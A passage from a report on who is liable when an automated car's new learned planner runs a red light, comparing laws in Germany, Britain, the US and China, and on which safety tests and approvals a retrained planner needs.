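The table compares three versions of the crash. At Level 2, the driver is supervising the car. At Level 3, she is reading, as the feature allows, and has received no request to take over. The Level 3 version is hypothetical, because UN Regulation 157 covers motorway-type roads, which rarely have traffic lights. At Level 4, the car is a driverless taxi with the same planner.

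| Place | Offence at Level 2 | Offence at Level 3 | Offence at Level 4 | Who pays the cyclist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Driver | Driver in law, but with a good defence | Technical supervisor, if she neglected her duties | Keeper's insurer at every level |
| Great Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in operation | Driver | Nobody in the car; the authorised company faces regulatory penalties | Authorised company and licensed operator face regulatory penalties | Insurer, but at Level 2 only if the driver was at fault |
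| California | Driver | Probably the person in the driver's seat | Nobody; the manufacturer receives a notice | Driver's insurer at Level 2, the company for a driverless taxi |
| Florida | Driver | The system counts as the operator | The system counts as the operator | Driver or owner at Level 2; less clear above it |
| China, under Shenzhen's rules | Driver | Driver | Owner or manager | Compulsory insurer, then driver or owner |

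### Germany

In Germany the cyclist does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake. Section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a car, normally its owner, liable for injuries and damage that its operation causes. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), notes that the keeper can escape liability only through force majeure, and that faults in a car's automation normally do not qualify. The cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, whether the planner used rules or a neural network.

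The driver is also liable under section 18 unless she proves that she took proper care. This would be hard to prove at Level 2, because watching for red lights was her job. At Level 3 she is still the driver in law, because anyone who activates such a function and uses it to control the car is its driver, even without steering by hand (Haufe's *§§ 1*, a reprint of the Act). But a court would have little reason to call her careless if she had turned away from the traffic, as section 1b allows, with no request to take over and nothing obviously wrong.

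The car's records could decide such a dispute. They include its position, the times when the system was driving and any requests to take over. If the records showed a request six seconds before the red light, her defence would be much weaker, though the Act does not specify how many seconds she has to respond.

In a driverless taxi, the technical supervisor replaces the driver. The presumption of fault does not apply to her, so the cyclist would have to prove that she neglected a duty, such as by ignoring an alert. If the planner ran the light without an alert, she probably did nothing wrong, and the cyclist would claim from the keeper. The keeper of a Level 4 vehicle must also maintain it regularly and check it each day before it sets off. Because of the added risk, parliament doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for personal injury to €10 million where an automated function causes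 the damage.

What happens after the insurer has paid remains unsettled. It can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the research service reports that these claims often fail because insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the system's data. If nobody can explain why a learned planner ran the light, the cost falls mainly on insurers and, through premiums, on car owners.

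German criminal law applies only to individuals. If the cyclist died, prosecutors would need to show that the driver, the supervisor or a particular engineer had been negligent. An engineer might be negligent for releasing a planner known to run red lights, but probably not for releasing one that had passed extensive tests, even if it later killed someone.

Parliament has since updated the Act's wording. The government's draft replaced "highly or fully automated", which covers only Level 3, with "automated". The Bundestag passed the amending act in March 2026, and the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) records the upper house's consent on 8 May.

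### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a self-driving test instead of the SAE levels. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the manufacturer must intend a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The manufacturer's intention alone would be enough for an SAE level.

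The updated car would fail this test because its driver has to monitor it, so she would answer for the red light like any other driver. For vehicles that pass, the Act creates three roles:

- The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control while an authorised feature is driving. She commits no offence through the way the car drives, so she would not answer for the red light. Her immunity ends if she fails to take over in the time that a transition demand allows, and it does not cover matters such as insurance.
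- The authorised self-driving entity is the company, often the manufacturer, that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives.
- The licensed operator oversees vehicles without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis.

If an authorised car ran a red light, the regulator could fine the company, order it to correct the software or suspend the authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false safety information commits a crime, and its senior managers may be guilty too.

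Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Act also lets a policy exclude the insured person's own injuries if she failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

At Level 2 the cyclist is in a weaker position than in Germany, because he has to show that the driver was negligent. She might not have been negligent if the car had been slowing normally and then accelerated through the light too quickly for her to react. He would then need to bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer.

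Much of the British scheme is not yet in operation. The government's draft statement of safety principles requires driving equivalent to that of "a careful and competent human driver". Its consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament still has to approve the final version. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* forecasts the consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) forecasts wider deployment from 2027. The draft has no separate principle on explainability because the government considered one unnecessary. A learned planner would therefore not fail simply because engineers could not explain its individual decisions.

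The rules on advertising are further along. On 7 July 2026 the government laid regulations before Parliament that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. A conviction can bring up to two years in prison, according to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026). A company presumably could not sell a Level 2 feature in Britain as "Full Self-Driving".

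### California, Florida and China

California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. That definition didn't help police in San Bruno in September 2025, when they stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which is not a fine. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV, which controls the company's permits.

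Florida treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. A fallback-ready user should therefore not get the ticket if the system runs a red light. But software cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, and the provision does not specify who should pay instead. Florida also makes the owner of an ordinary car liable when someone who borrows it drives negligently. It is unclear how that rule applies when the operator is a computer program.

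China wrote its national Road Traffic Safety Law for human drivers, and several cities have added their own rules. Under Shenzhen's rules, in force since August 2022, the police hold the driver responsible for a traffic violation even if the system was driving. If the car has no driver, they hold its owner or manager responsible. The responsible person also compensates the victim for whatever compulsory insurance does not cover, and can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A Level 3 user in Shenzhen would therefore be responsible if the system ran a red light, but a British user-in-charge would not.

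### The prosecutions after Tempe and Gardena

Two fatal crashes in the United States led to criminal charges, both times only against the person in the driver's seat.

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it recognised the danger, a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed the braking by one second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, had been looking down at her phone.

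The car was a Level 4 prototype under J3016. It classified objects with trained models, but engineers had written the rule that delayed the braking. Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The crash in Gardena, California, is closer to the red-light example. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a motorway with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit a Honda Civic, killing its two occupants. Autopilot did not yet respond to traffic lights, so stopping was entirely Riad's task. Autopilot used neural networks to recognise objects, but its planner used written code. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest,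 and a judge sentenced him to two years of probation in 2023.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operators of automated systems to the parts of a car that deform in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In her account, people blamed the operators even though the design of the systems had limited what the operators could understand and do.

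This could happen to a careful driver of the updated car. Suppose she approaches a red light at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The car normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², so it has to start 32 m before the line. This time the planner does not brake there. She takes one second to be sure it won't, and the car covers 13.9 m. She takes another 0.7 seconds to move her foot to the pedal, and the car covers 9.7 m more. She now has 8.5 m left, but even hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 13.8 m, so the car stops about 5 m past the line. She could have avoided this only by braking before the car normally would, which would defeat the purpose of the feature. The police could still fine her for running the light, although she was watching the road throughout.

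One objection to Elish's idea is that the operator sometimes deserves the blame. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the safety board concluded that she would probably have avoided the crash if she had. Elish's term describes blame that falls on the wrong person, so anyone who uses it must first establish how much the operator could have done. The Tempe case looks like a partial example at most. Vasquez made a serious mistake, but so did Uber, and only she faced a charge.

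Critics can also argue that supervisors would have less reason to pay attention if the law excused them whenever the automation made the first mistake. The evidence on takeovers suggests this argument has limits, since drivers on the test track crashed even while looking at the obstacle. Punishment can discourage a driver from picking up her phone, but it is much less likely to help her recognise an error she does not expect.

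A third objection is that a court can find more than one party responsible. Prosecutors in Tempe and Gardena each charged only one party, but a civil jury in Florida found more than one responsible.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged near Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), Insurance Journal (2026) reports. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe whose occupants were standing outside. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

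As in Gardena, the car's planner was written code, and neural networks recognised objects. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and had not warned drivers adequately. The car's data were important evidence. According to News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026), Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the complete record, and their experts recovered it from the car's computer in October 2024. The data indicated that the system had detected the stop sign and the parked vehicle but had neither issued a collision warning nor braked. The safety researcher Missy Cummings testified that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as other manufacturers did. Tesla argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and that his recklessness alone caused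 the crash.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, and Florida law limited Tesla to its own share:

33% × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $243 million. Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages, so News Anyway is wrong about that part when it concludes that Tesla had to bear the whole penalty because McGee was not a defendant.

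Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, and no decision on the appeal has been found so far.

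On appeal, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the verdict overturned or the punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays an Electrek report. If the court multiplied Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the cap would be about $129 million and the total award would fall to $172 million. If it multiplied the full compensatory damages of $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the award would not change.

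Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle innovation, Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability rewards companies for making safer products. Both effects are possible, and one verdict is not enough to tell which is stronger. Nor is this verdict typical, since two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023.

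Tesla settled at least two other cases in 2026. One concerned a 2023 crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The other concerned a 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, and the settlement avoided a jury trial over Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Both crashes happened before Tesla publicly released a learned planner, so both cars probably planned with written rules. No judgment or settlement has been found that clearly involves a learned planner, and a settlement would not set a precedent in any case.

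### What learning changes about proof

Lawyers usually distinguish three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked brake line. A design defect makes the product unreasonably dangerous even when the factory follows the design exactly. A warning defect is a failure to inform users of a danger.

A learned planner that runs a red light seldom has a manufacturing defect, because every car with that software version has the same weights. The cyclist would normally have to show a defect in the design or the warnings. With the old planner, an expert might have found a faulty line of code. Since a neural network may contain no such line, the cyclist's lawyers would have to rely on other evidence:

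- Training data: the network may have seen very few examples of partly hidden traffic lights.
- Testing: the manufacturer's own tests may have revealed the problem before release, or may have left out such junctions altogether.
- Warnings: the manual may still have described the weaknesses of the old planner.
- Safer alternatives: a separate check for red lights might have stopped the car at little cost.

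Experts can also replay the crash. Suppose they run each planner 100 times on the recorded sensor data, with small variations, and the old planner stops every time while the new one stops 60 times. That would be good evidence that the update caused the crash, without anyone having to explain the network. But the test requires the recording, the exact software version and a suitable simulator, and the manufacturer normally has all three. The dispute over data in Benavides suggests that access to them can matter a great deal.

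A planner that is safer overall but caused this particular crash is a harder case. Suppose that out of every million red lights, the old planner runs ten and the new one runs four, only one of which the old planner would also have run. The update then prevents nine errors and introduces three. A cyclist injured through one of those three can prove that the old planner would have stopped, even though the manufacturer has proof that the update cut errors by more than half.

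A court that compares the two planners as complete designs would probably favour the manufacturer. The cyclist has a better argument if the alternative he proposes is the new planner with a red-light check, because that design would keep the benefits of the update and might have prevented his injury. The manufacturer could answer that the check would cause other crashes, for example by braking hard for another lane's lights. The court can settle that question with test results, without knowing how the network reached its decision.

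California makes this easier for claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has changed some of these rules through Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive. Under both, a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

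The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. Previously, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the car left its control. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that installs a learned planner through an update therefore cannot rely on the car having been safe when it was sold.

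Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better product, including an update, later becomes available. If the manufacturer fixes the red-light problem a month after the crash, the fix alone does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

Two further changes concern proof. First, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the disclosure of relevant evidence. Germany's act implementing the directive, published on 27 October 2026, extends such orders to third parties such as suppliers and software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A defendant may have to compile documents that do not exist yet. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, but this presumption does not apply when a third party refuses. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product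 Liability Act*, written about the draft, lists design records, testing materials and product monitoring data among the evidence that a court may demand. For a learned planner, this evidence could include pre-release test results.

Second, the court presumes a defect in three situations: when the defendant withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose, when the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

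If a driverless taxi runs a red light, there is a strong argument that it malfunctioned. At Level 2, the manufacturer could reply that it sold a feature for a supervising driver, who had to expect occasional errors. Courts will have to decide whether that makes running the light normal behaviour, or whether it is still a malfunction in a system that reads traffic lights.

Under the directive, unlike Florida law, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as the driver, also contributed to the damage. If the Benavides facts arose under the new directive and a court found the car defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, which on the jury's figures would be $129 million instead of $43 million. It could then seek a contribution from the driver. The directive does not provide for the $200 million in punitive damages.

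The new rules on evidence may also help German insurers. An insurer that has compensated the cyclist can take over his claim against the manufacturer and use these rules, which could ease the difficulties the research service described. How much the rules help will depend on how readily courts accept that a claim is plausible.

It is unclear whether the new rules would cover a car sold in 2024 if the manufacturer replaces its planner in 2027. They could, because the directive treats a substantial modification through software as a new placing on the market. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. A manufacturer that had planned from the start to update the planner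 might argue that it foresaw the change. The cyclist could answer that planning to send updates did not amount to assessing a planner that did not yet exist.

The rules will also take effect unevenly across Europe. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive generally creates no obligations between private parties until a country adopts its own law, so an injured cyclist in Vienna could be worse off than one in Munich.

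### The computer driver

In *Winning the Imitation Game* and related articles, William Widen and Philip Koopman argue that the law should treat an automated driving system as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. The manufacturer would be liable when the computer driver breached that duty, and no one would need to search for a defect. If the computer driver ran a red light where a careful person would have stopped, it would be negligent, and its training data would be irrelevant.

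Cost is a strong argument for the proposal. A case about a red light may need only a witness or a video. A product liability case about a neural network needs software experts and months of disclosure, which may cost more than the cyclist could recover for a broken leg.

Widen and Koopman also cover cases where the person and the system share the driving. After a request to take over, the computer driver would keep its duty of care for at least ten seconds. A driver using a feature like the updated car's would remain responsible for supervising it, as long as the car monitored her attention effectively. This partly answers Elish's concern, because a manufacturer could not blame the driver for inattention that its design had allowed.

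In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), tort law specialist Mark Geistfeld instead proposes judging the design by how the fleet performs, because all cars with the same software effectively have the same driver. A single crash would not make the design defective if premarket tests had shown the fleet to be at least twice as safe as conventional cars and the manufacturer had warned buyers about the remaining risk. On this view, a duty of care applied to one error at a time fails to account for the crashes that the software prevented.

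Widen and Koopman's proposal would still reward a safer fleet. Suppose human drivers cause 100 red-light crashes a year in a region, computer drivers cause 20 over the same distance, and each crash costs €500,000 on average. Human drivers' insurers would have paid €50 million, and the manufacturers would pay €10 million. The manufacturers largely avoid this cost today and would probably pass it on in the price of the car, but owners should pay less for insurance. Under Geistfeld's rule, the victims of those 20 crashes might receive nothing from the manufacturer, and somebody else would have to cover their losses.

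A human standard may also be too low for a machine. A car with cameras on all sides might avoid a cyclist whom no human driver could have seen. If it hit him, the computer driver would still have met the human standard, and the cyclist would lose his claim. Germany's strict liability for keepers would already compensate him without any inquiry into the planner. The proposal is therefore most useful where victims must prove fault, as in most American states.

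Negligence law already compares a driver's conduct with that of a reasonable person and does not usually examine what she was thinking. This weakens another objection from some lawyers, that software cannot be called negligent because it has no intentions and cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. The British draft principles make a similar comparison with a careful and competent driver, but to decide which vehicles to authorise, not who pays after a crash.

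### Manufacturers' promises to accept liability

Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz made a similar statement in 2022 about Drive Pilot, its Level 3 motorway feature. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking in China.

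The last two promises covered limited risks, since BYD's applied only to parking and Drive Pilot worked only in slow motorway traffic when it was introduced. A promise's value also depends on its form. A chief executive's statement at a conference may not be enforceable, while a term in the sales contract may protect the buyer but give the cyclist no claim. If the manufacturer promises to pay only when its system caused the crash, the cyclist or his insurer still has to prove that it did. A company also cannot take over a driver's criminal conviction or licence points.

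Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering their Level 3 systems because of high costs and low demand, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The Mercedes-Benz promise will therefore apply to few new cars for now. None of the three promises would cover the updated car's motorway feature, because the driver still has to supervise it.

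## What has to be tested and approved again?

A new planner can leave the car at Level 2 and still make much of its safety evidence out of date. Brake measurements are still valid, because the update did not change the brakes. But a simulation in which the old planner stopped for a parked lorry is no evidence that the new one will stop. The manufacturer has to work out which test results still apply and repeat the other tests. In many countries, it must also show the change to an authority before releasing the update.

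### The main safety standards

Engineers use several standards for this work. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

| Document | What it covers | Work on a learned planner | Work after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Rate each hazard and develop the system with matching rigour | Analyse the effects of the change and repeat the affected work |
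| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without any fault | Find situations that trigger dangerous behaviour | Test the known situations again and look for new ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in vehicles | Set requirements for the data and the model, and collect evidence that they hold | Reassess the data, the model and the evidence |
| UL 4600 (2020, since revised) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Write a safety case | Revise the safety case |
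| SAE J3321 (2026) | Testing of AI components and tools | Choose from the methods it describes | Nothing mandatory |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600 covers only vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to the updated car, but the manufacturer can still write a safety case.

SAE International's J3321, *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), is an information report with no mandatory requirements. It covers only verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it works for its purpose). ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole life of an AI component, from the first requirements to its use on the road.

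### Hazard analysis

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the hazard from each malfunction on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid harm. The ratings determine whether the hazard needs an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

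For example, a memory fault in the updated car might make the motorway feature steer out of the lane. At 130 km/h this could kill someone (S3), and the car often travels at that speed (E4). The hazard gets level C if at least 90% of drivers could correct the steering in time (controllability C2), and level D if fewer could (C3).

The new planner can change this rating even though the memory chip is the same, because drivers who hardly ever see an error may react later when the chip fails. The test-track crashes involved an obstacle rather than a steering fault, so they do not establish what the rating should be. But a manufacturer that keeps the old rating is assuming that drivers will be as alert as they were before the update.

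ISO 26262 is little help when the planner makes a bad decision and nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a design, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a limit of the design. For the old planner, a lorry merging in heavy rain might have been one.

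The list of triggering conditions is still useful for testing after the update, but it is probably incomplete. The textbook and learned planners in Look's study failed in different scenes, so a manufacturer should expect the new planner to have weaknesses that nobody looked for in the old one. ISO 21448 puts these unknown hazardous situations in their own category, and the team has to search for them by varying scenes, studying crash reports and driving in unfamiliar places.

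### Requirements that used to be code

The learned planner has no headway setting to check, so the team now has to write a requirement for the car's behaviour, such as a gap of at least one second in 99.9% of following situations, and measure whether the planner meets it. The team may also have to search the old code for rules that nobody wrote down as requirements because the software always applied them.

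Code coverage, the share of lines and branches that tests have run, also loses most of its value when a neural network replaces ordinary code. A single input runs nearly all the code that multiplies the network's weights, so full coverage is easy to reach and provides almost no evidence of how well the network drives. The code itself still needs testing, because a programming error in it could corrupt every decision.

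### Training and test data

For a learned component, data partly replace the specification used for written code. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers set requirements for the data, such as which road types and weather to include and how accurate the labels must be. They also keep the test data separate from the training data.

That separation is hard to maintain over many updates. Suppose customers' cars have recorded 500 scenes with partly hidden traffic lights, and the planner ran some of the lights. To fix this quickly, the team trains on all 500 scenes. If the retrained planner then passes them all, it may only have learned those junctions. If the team instead trains on 400 and the planner passes all of the remaining 100, which come from other junctions, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3% of similar scenes. Once engineers have used those 100 results to choose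 between versions, they need new scenes for the next test.

### Simulation and road tests

A simulator can replay every scene that the old planner handled safely and show where the new one does worse. Each scene takes little effort to run, so the team can test many of them. If the new planner passes 30,000 independent scenes without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenes of that kind.

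The main risk is that the simulated scenes may not match real driving. They include only situations that somebody recorded or imagined, and the simulator may get the sensors or the other drivers wrong. Scores can also be misleading. Xiong and colleagues found that a program that only accelerates could win in HUGSIM's most extreme scenes. A June 2026 amendment to the draft UN rules on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

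Developers increasingly use generative AI to write test scenarios and even code. SAE International points out that this adds another step to verify. If the model that writes the scenarios rarely includes a cyclist riding against traffic, the planner can pass every test without encountering one.

Track tests then show whether the real car behaves as the simulated one did, and road tests reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. For a Level 2 feature, the manufacturer should test with ordinary drivers as well as trained staff.

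### Why road miles are not enough

The obvious proof of safety would be to drive the car until its record is better than that of human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far that would be. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With the formula used earlier for crashes, and no deaths during the test:

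miles = −ln(0.05) / rate = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 11 billion miles to show that a system is better than human drivers if its true death rate is 20% lower.

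Even 275 million miles may be too few to test the updated car's feature, because the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average for all roads, and motorways are safer than most. If the human rate on comparable motorways were 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, the test would need 600 million miles.

The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, which is a problem for any company that updates its software. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, but those miles span several generations of software. A manufacturer with 100,000 cars that each use the feature for 20 miles a day collects 2 million miles daily and reaches 275 million in about 20 weeks. If it retrains the planner every six weeks, each version drives only 84 million miles.

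### How much evidence survives a retraining?

If a retraining wiped out all earlier evidence, this manufacturer could never reach 275 million miles. If all the evidence survived, it would get there during the fourth version. The truth is probably in between, and a simple model shows how much has to survive. Suppose that a fraction w of the accumulated evidence still counts after each retraining. After many versions, the evidence approaches:

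84 million × (1 + w + w² + …) = 84 million / (1 − w)

With w at one half, the total never exceeds 168 million miles. To reach 275 million, w has to be about 0.7, so even with no deaths, the manufacturer would have to justify carrying over about 70% of its evidence every six weeks.

There are reasonable arguments for carrying over some of it:

- The cameras, brakes and safety layer may be unchanged, so tests of those parts still apply.
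- The retrained planner may have nearly the same structure and data as before, and a direct comparison on thousands of scenes can show where its decisions differ.
- A long run of updates that each reduced the number of errors is evidence that the company's development process works, even if no single version drove far.

The case against depends on how rare fatal errors are. Two versions can agree in 99,999 scenes out of 100,000 and differ in one where a mistake kills somebody. Comparing versions on known scenes is least informative about strange situations, where a small change in the weights might matter most. A company's good record with past updates is also less reassuring if the company has just changed its training method.

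Evidence about unchanged parts lets the manufacturer skip new brake tests, but it does little to reduce the driving needed to test the planner, because it doesn't show how safe the planner is. Suppose past driving had established that everything except the planner causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The planner would then have to cause fewer than 0.99 deaths over the same distance, and showing that from scratch would take about 303 million miles without a death caused by the planner.

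How much has to be tested again depends on the design of the software. A safety case for stopping at red lights might rest on separate tests of light detection, planning and braking. If the update replaces only the planner, the detection tests remain valid because the camera software hasn't changed. If the update introduces an end-to-end network, the same training may have altered both detection and planning, so only the braking tests clearly remain valid.

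Past miles should therefore count least when a network first replaces written rules. They should count more when the same network is later retrained, provided that the manufacturer compares the versions directly and explains why the earlier results still apply. Nobody can reliably measure w, though, so a manufacturer that gives a precise value for it is mostly expressing a judgement.

### When an update needs approval

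In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156 covers later software changes and requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures that an authority audits. The concern, according to a recital in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, is that an update may affect how other approved systems in the vehicle work.

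For the overnight update, the manufacturer has to:

1. identify the cars that will receive the new planner and check that it is compatible with their hardware and software;
2. find out which other systems it interacts with, such as emergency braking;
3. assess whether it affects an approved system, or adds or changes functions compared with the approved vehicle;
4. contact the approval authority if it does;
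5. keep records of the assessment and tell owners what the update changes.

The authority may find that revised paperwork is enough, extend the existing approval after further tests, or require a new approval. If the approval changes, the relevant software gets a new identification number, which inspectors can use to check that a car is running an approved version.

The motorway feature is approved under UN Regulation 171, and its planner decides how the car steers and brakes, so the manufacturer should submit a replacement planner to the authority. Retraining the planner for smoother braking is a harder case. The manufacturer could reasonably argue that nothing in the approved description has changed, although the retraining may have altered thousands of other decisions. Regulation 156 sets no threshold for the number of changed decisions. The manufacturer makes the initial assessment and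 has a commercial reason to avoid delay, so the authority's audit of its procedures is an important check.

Regulators disagree about how often manufacturers should return to an authority for approval of model updates. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One stated advantage is that manufacturers would not need a new approval for model updates. This is sensible for frequent small updates, which would otherwise overwhelm the authorities. It would work poorly for replacing a whole planner, because good procedures do not show how a particular network drives.

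### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). They do not cover assisted driving, according to AFP's report *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026). The rules would apply to the updated car's feature only if the manufacturer sold a version that no longer needed a supervising driver.

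The forum adopted two texts with the same core requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 (document WP.29/2026/137) falls under a 1958 agreement whose member countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (document WP.29/2026/139) falls under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition. Its members include the United States, Canada and China.

This explains part of the confusion over when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues, put the date roughly a month away, while a UN official told AFP the rules would take effect in January 2027. January is right for Regulation 185. The treaty notification from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. The regulation enters into force around 30 January 2027 unless more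 than a fifth of them object, which would take 13 of the 62 parties that AFP counted.

The global technical regulation has no comparable date for manufacturers. The June vote established it, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country must then start its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must notify the forum and give its reasons. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is already using the text as a basis for more detailed national requirements. China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 applies first to new vehicle types and to all types from July 2028, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The estimate of a month is not consistent with either agreement.

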